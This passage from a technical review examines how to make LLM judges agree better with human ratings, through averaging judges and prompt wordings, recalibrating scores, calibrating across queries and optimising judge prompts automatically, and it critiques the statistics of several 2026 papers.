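Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that on the last two criteria, no panel of such judges would ever match one person, however large. That depends on how they extrapolate from five judges. They assume that each extra judge brings about 60% of the improvement of the one before, but the variance formula predicts a slower decline. If each judge has a correlation of $r$ with people and $c$ with the other judges, the average of $k$ judges has a correlation of

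$$r_k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,c}}$$

which approaches $r/\sqrt{c}$ as the panel grows. With their own values of $c$, about 0.35, the limit is 0.49 for hallucinations, which is above the person's 0.44. For linguistic acceptability it is 0.42, just below the person's 0.43. A large panel might therefore match one rater, although developers could run out of sufficiently different models first.

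Strong judges may gain less from being combined. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested judges on debate speeches, combining three weak judges helped slightly and combining strong ones had no effect.

### Combining five wordings

Subasic and colleagues tried four ways of combining the scores from their five wordings. "Majority" takes the most common score, and "average" takes the mean. "Plurality" takes the most common score only if more than half of the wordings agree on it, and otherwise discards the item. (This reverses the usual meanings of "majority" and "plurality".) "Plurality with average" uses the mean for the items that plurality would discard. The table shows Pearson's r with human ratings.

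| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Majority | Average | Plurality | Plurality with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging beat the original prompt on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12. By the formula for $r_k$, gains of this size would mean that scores from different wordings correlate with one another at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Taking the most common score did worse than the original prompt on two datasets, perhaps because it loses information. For example, scores of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5 become a 3, just as five scores of 3 do.

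Subasic and colleagues recommend plurality, which has the highest correlation in every row. But plurality covers fewer items: on tasks with more than two possible answers, more than half of the wordings agreed on only 59% of items. The rest are probably harder, and dropping hard items raises a correlation even if no score changes. Suppose a judge's errors have the same variance as true quality on 60% of responses, and six times that variance on the other 40%. The judge's correlation with true quality is 0.50 over all responses and 0.71 over the easier 60%.

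A fair test would calculate the correlation for plain averaging on only the items that plurality keeps, or compare methods that keep every item. Plurality with average keeps every item, and it beats plain averaging only on Upheld. Even that result is doubtful, because the paper gives both methods the same 95% interval on Upheld, 0.48 to 0.62, and 0.61 is almost at the top of it. One of the figures may be a misprint.

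Discarding items can still be useful if people then rate them. In that case, the developer should report the share discarded along with the correlation.

### More wordings or more runs?

Five wordings take five judge calls, and a developer could instead use those calls to run one prompt five times. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two, so some of their gain may come from judging repeatedly rather than from varying the wording. They ran their judges at a temperature close to zero, where repeated runs mostly agree, so a fair comparison would need a higher temperature.

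In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6 27B judge 40 pairs of responses with 48 prompt wordings, several times each. They split the variation in its verdicts into a part due to wording ($V_w$) and a part due to randomness between runs ($V_r$). At a temperature of 1, $V_w$ was 0.011 and $V_r$ was 0.354. At a temperature of 0, $V_w$ was 0.054 and $V_r$ was 0.006.

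Averaging five runs of one wording leaves a variance of $V_w + V_r/5$, while one run of each of five wordings leaves $(V_w + V_r)/5$. Setting aside the effect of the order of the two responses, the results are:

| Temperature | Five runs of one wording | One run of each of five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.012 |

Repeated runs reduce variation almost as much as different wordings do at the high temperature, but they barely help at zero, where varying the wording removes most of the variation. However, these variances measure how far the combined verdict is from the judge's average over all wordings, which may differ from people's view. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) makes the same point about repeated runs and suggests starting with three to five, because more votes can't correct an error the judge makes consistently.

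To save calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether the first verdict would match the plurality. If it predicts a match, they keep the first verdict. Otherwise, they run the judge with the other wordings too. They report that this averages 1.99 calls per item instead of five and reproduces 86% of the full method's decisions.

The figure of 1.99 calls per item is probably too low for tasks with more than two answers. It assumes that 69% of all items stop after one call, but the small model recognises 69% of only the *stable* items, meaning those whose first verdict matches the plurality. Only 44% of items on these tasks were stable. The small model also wrongly stops on 15% of the unstable items, so about 39% of all items would stop after one call, and the average would be about three calls. On yes/no tasks, the first verdict matched the plurality 95% of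 the time, so there is little reason to combine wordings.

### Correcting the level of the scores

If a judge is a point too generous under every wording, averaging leaves it a point too generous. Linear recalibration can fix this. People rate a sample of responses, and the developer fits a straight line that predicts the human score $h$ from the judge's score $m$:

$$\hat h = a + b\,m, \qquad b = r\,\frac{s_h}{s_m}, \qquad a = \bar h - b\,\bar m$$

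Here $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. For the judge that scored each of four responses one point too high, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is −1, so the corrected scores match the human scores exactly.

Recalibrating scores with a fitted line leaves Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau unchanged if the slope is positive. If the scores correlate negatively with human judgements, the slope is negative and the recalibration reverses the order of the scores.

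Recalibration can't make a weak judge accurate either. With $r = 0.5$, the corrected scores have only half the spread of the human scores, because the safest prediction from a weak judge is close to the average. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point, the root-mean-square error after correction is $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or 0.87 points, compared with 1 point for giving every response the average score. Few corrected scores would reach the top of the scale, so a rule that accepts only the best scores might reject nearly everything. Stretching the scores to match the human spread would avoid this, but it would raise the error to $\sqrt{2(1-0.5)}$, or 1 point, the same as always giving the average.

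A modest number of ratings can remove most of a simple bias. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) fitted a straight-line correction to 100 rated responses, which reduced a bias of 0.71 points on a five-point scale to less than 0.08. A neural network that could fit a curve did better than the line with 1,500 ratings (an r of 0.92 against 0.90) but not with 100. However, Morandi simulated the judge by distorting scores from GPT-4 and used the undistorted scores in place of human ratings. The distortion included a bend that no straight line can fit, so the neural network may have less of an advantage with a real judge.

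Correcting scores separately for different groups of responses *can* change the overall correlation. The reward model that scored poems two points too high and programs two points too low had an overall correlation of −0.2. Subtracting 2 from the poems' scores and adding 2 to the programs' raises the correlation to 1. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to groups such as comparisons in which one answer is much longer than the other.

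### Putting different questions on one scale

Scores that come from comparisons have no common level across questions, so each question needs its own correction. Collecting human ratings for each question would defeat the purpose of using a judge. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, instead estimate the corrections from the judge's own answers to a fixed list of yes/no criteria. They use the method to judge search results:

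1. The judge reads ten documents at a time and scores their relevance to a query. The method keeps only the differences between these scores and combines them into a Bradley–Terry score $\theta$ for each document.
2. The judge then checks each document against five criteria, from whether its topic relates to the query to whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. A statistical model finds the shift $\alpha_j$ and stretch $\tau_j$ for each query $j$ that best explain which documents passed:

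$$P(\text{document passes criterion } c) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\,\theta + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big)$$

Each criterion has the same difficulty $\beta_c$ and sharpness $\gamma_c$ for all queries, which links the queries together. The calibrated score is $\tau_j\theta + \alpha_j$.

For example, suppose two documents for different queries both have $\theta = 1$, and both queries have a stretch of 1. Few documents for the first query pass the criteria, so its shift is −2 and the first document's calibrated score is −1. The second query has a shift of +1, so the second document's calibrated score is 2. For the criterion "directly answers the query" ($\beta = 0.71$, $\gamma = 1.16$), the model gives the first document a 12% probability of passing and the second document an 82% probability.

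Schmidt and colleagues compared the results with grades from 46 human annotators. Calibration raised the Spearman correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. For single documents pooled over all queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the collection. Calibration can't change the order of documents within a query, because the stretch is always positive. It therefore helps to find queries with poor results or to set one relevance threshold for all queries, but not to pick the best document for a query.

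The annotators answered four questions designed to resemble the judge's criteria, so agreement may be higher than it would be under other guidelines. On passages that TREC's assessors had graded independently, the calibrated scores had pooled correlations of 0.65 and 0.60 in two years. Those grades have only four levels, which limits how high the correlations can be. Schmidt and colleagues calculate that if the method had ordered every query's passages exactly as the assessors did, the correlations would have been 0.77 and 0.74.

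### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Recalibration can't help a judge that applies the wrong criterion, but a better prompt might. Automatic optimisers search for one by having a language model use the judge's mistakes on human-labelled items to propose a new prompt. The optimiser then tests the new prompt and carries the best version into the next round.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, built an optimiser that can also write code to look for patterns in the mistakes. They compared it with two existing optimisers, GEPA and TextGrad, on prompts for a GPT-4o judge that checks the work of a recruiting assistant at LinkedIn. The table shows the judge's average kappa with human labels over seven runs of each optimiser.

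| Criterion | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Employment type | 0.56 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Unsound inference | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

SPEAR selected its prompts on the same items that produced these figures, so they may be too high. Lu and colleagues also ran a test with half of those items held out. For employment type, SPEAR's prompt had a kappa of 0.82 on the items used for optimisation but 0.38 on the held-out half, where GEPA's prompt reached 0.69. SPEAR stayed ahead on the other two criteria. Each half had only about 65 items, so these kappas are imprecise, but the fall from 0.82 to 0.38 is a strong reason not to trust a prompt's score on the items used to optimise it.

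The most successful changes did more than reword the prompt. In one run on job location, SPEAR found that many mistakes involved commuting distances and added rules about which locations the judge should accept as evidence. Kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.76 on the items used for selection. Like an expert's rubric, such rules give the judge information about the labels that the original prompt left out.

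*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt optimisers on a stream of new material. Two judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, scored 500 turns from shopping-chatbot conversations for problems such as toxicity. At six points in the stream, the optimiser revised the prompt using only the human ratings of earlier turns, so each prompt was tested on turns it had not been tuned on. In streams where low human scores came first and higher ones later, the judges' mean absolute error against the human ratings over the whole stream was lower than with the original prompt, by 8% to 33% for GPT-5.4 nano and 30% to 44% for Gemma 4. No optimiser was best for both judges.

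Just after the human scores rose, however, three of the 12 combinations of judge and optimiser had errors 8% to 12% larger than those of the original prompt. In all three, the optimiser had rewritten only the rubric. They recovered after further revisions. The errors may have grown because the new rubrics partly reflected how low the scores usually were, which reduces the average error only until the scores change. A linear recalibration using the same ratings might have produced some of the same gain without a new prompt, but Kleinkop and colleagues measured improvement only against the original prompt. They also gave the optimisers an immediate human rating for every turn, which few real systems could provide.

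In smaller projects, noise can easily be mistaken for improvement. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) revised a judge prompt about 50 times with an AI agent, and kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so the team tested changes one at a time and ignored small movements. They also rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an optimiser that adds scored examples to the prompt raised agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86 (one minus the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1). It drew examples from 20 labelled items and was tested on only ten others, so one or two changed verdicts per criterion could account for the gain.
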